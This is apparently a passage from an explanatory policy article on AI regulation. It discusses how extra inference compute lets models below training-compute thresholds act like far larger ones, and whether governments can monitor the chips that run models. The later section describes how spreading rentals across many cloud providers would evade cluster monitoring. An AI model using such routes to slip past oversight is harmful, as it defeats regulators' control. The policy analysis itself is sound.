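### Can longer thinking get around the line?

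The training-compute figure also doesn't reflect what a model can do with more inference compute. Ord describes a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. With 10,000 times more inference compute, it might perform like a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 100 times the threshold.

In Ruiloba Portilla's data, making up for a tenfold cut in training compute took about 14 times as many tokens. At that rate, a thousandfold cut would take about 3,000 times as many, so Ord's factor of 10,000 is reasonable as an exchange rate. But the rate probably wouldn't hold for so large a cut, because performance levels off beyond some amount of thinking.

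A smaller model may also fall furthest behind on the hardest tasks. Ruiloba Portilla compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with gpt-oss-20b, which had a ninth of the training compute. On a test of scientific programming, each extra token improved the larger model's score about five times as much as the smaller model's. On an easier test of using software tools, the smaller model gained more per token.

Ruiloba Portilla concludes that limits on training compute are still useful, but that regulators should account for a jump in ability from longer thinking. The analysis was part of a fellowship at MIRI, which has an interest in such limits because it has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Ord also thinks regulators should keep limits on training compute, but warns that developers are finding ways to use more inference before performance levels off. OpenAI's o3 could use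 10,000 times as much compute on a task as the company's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini.

If an ordinary answer costs one cent, an answer that uses 10,000 times as much inference costs $100. A million of those answers would cost $100 million, which few attackers could pay. Longer thinking therefore mainly helps a model below the threshold cause harm that requires only a few answers.

Ord suggests that regulators could test what models can do with a large inference budget, and use the results alongside or instead of training compute. The EU's law already allows its AI Office to designate a model as risky because of its abilities, but California's law doesn't. Such tests cost more than adding up FLOP, and testers have to think of a dangerous ability before they can test for it.

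### Watching the chips that run models

Governments could also monitor the computers on which models run. Pilz and colleagues point out that the size of a developer's computing clusters limits how capable a model it can train and how many copies it can deploy. Governments that controlled access to the largest clusters could monitor the most capable models and respond quickly when someone deployed a harmful one on a large scale.

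This would work best against harms that take millions of hours. A million human-equivalent workers would need about 67,000 H100-equivalents and roughly 75 megawatts of power, which would be hard to hide in one place. But unlike chips training a model together, which must exchange data constantly, separate copies can do separate jobs in different cities. Somebody could rent 1,000 chips from each of 67 companies, and none of the companies would see anything unusual. Ord expects inspections of data centers, identity checks on cloud customers and limits on chip exports to become less effective as more computing goes to inference.

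To find such a customer, a government would need rental records from many companies, probably in several countries, and would have to recognize when one buyer was using different names. It would also need to know what the copies were doing, because copies committing fraud use chips in much the same way as copies answering customers' emails.

Monitoring large clusters does almost nothing to prevent harms that need only a few answers from a model. Someone can get 100 hours of expert work from the best open-weight model by renting 24 chips for a day or less, for under $2,000. To monitor every rental of that size, a government would have to watch thousands of ordinary businesses.
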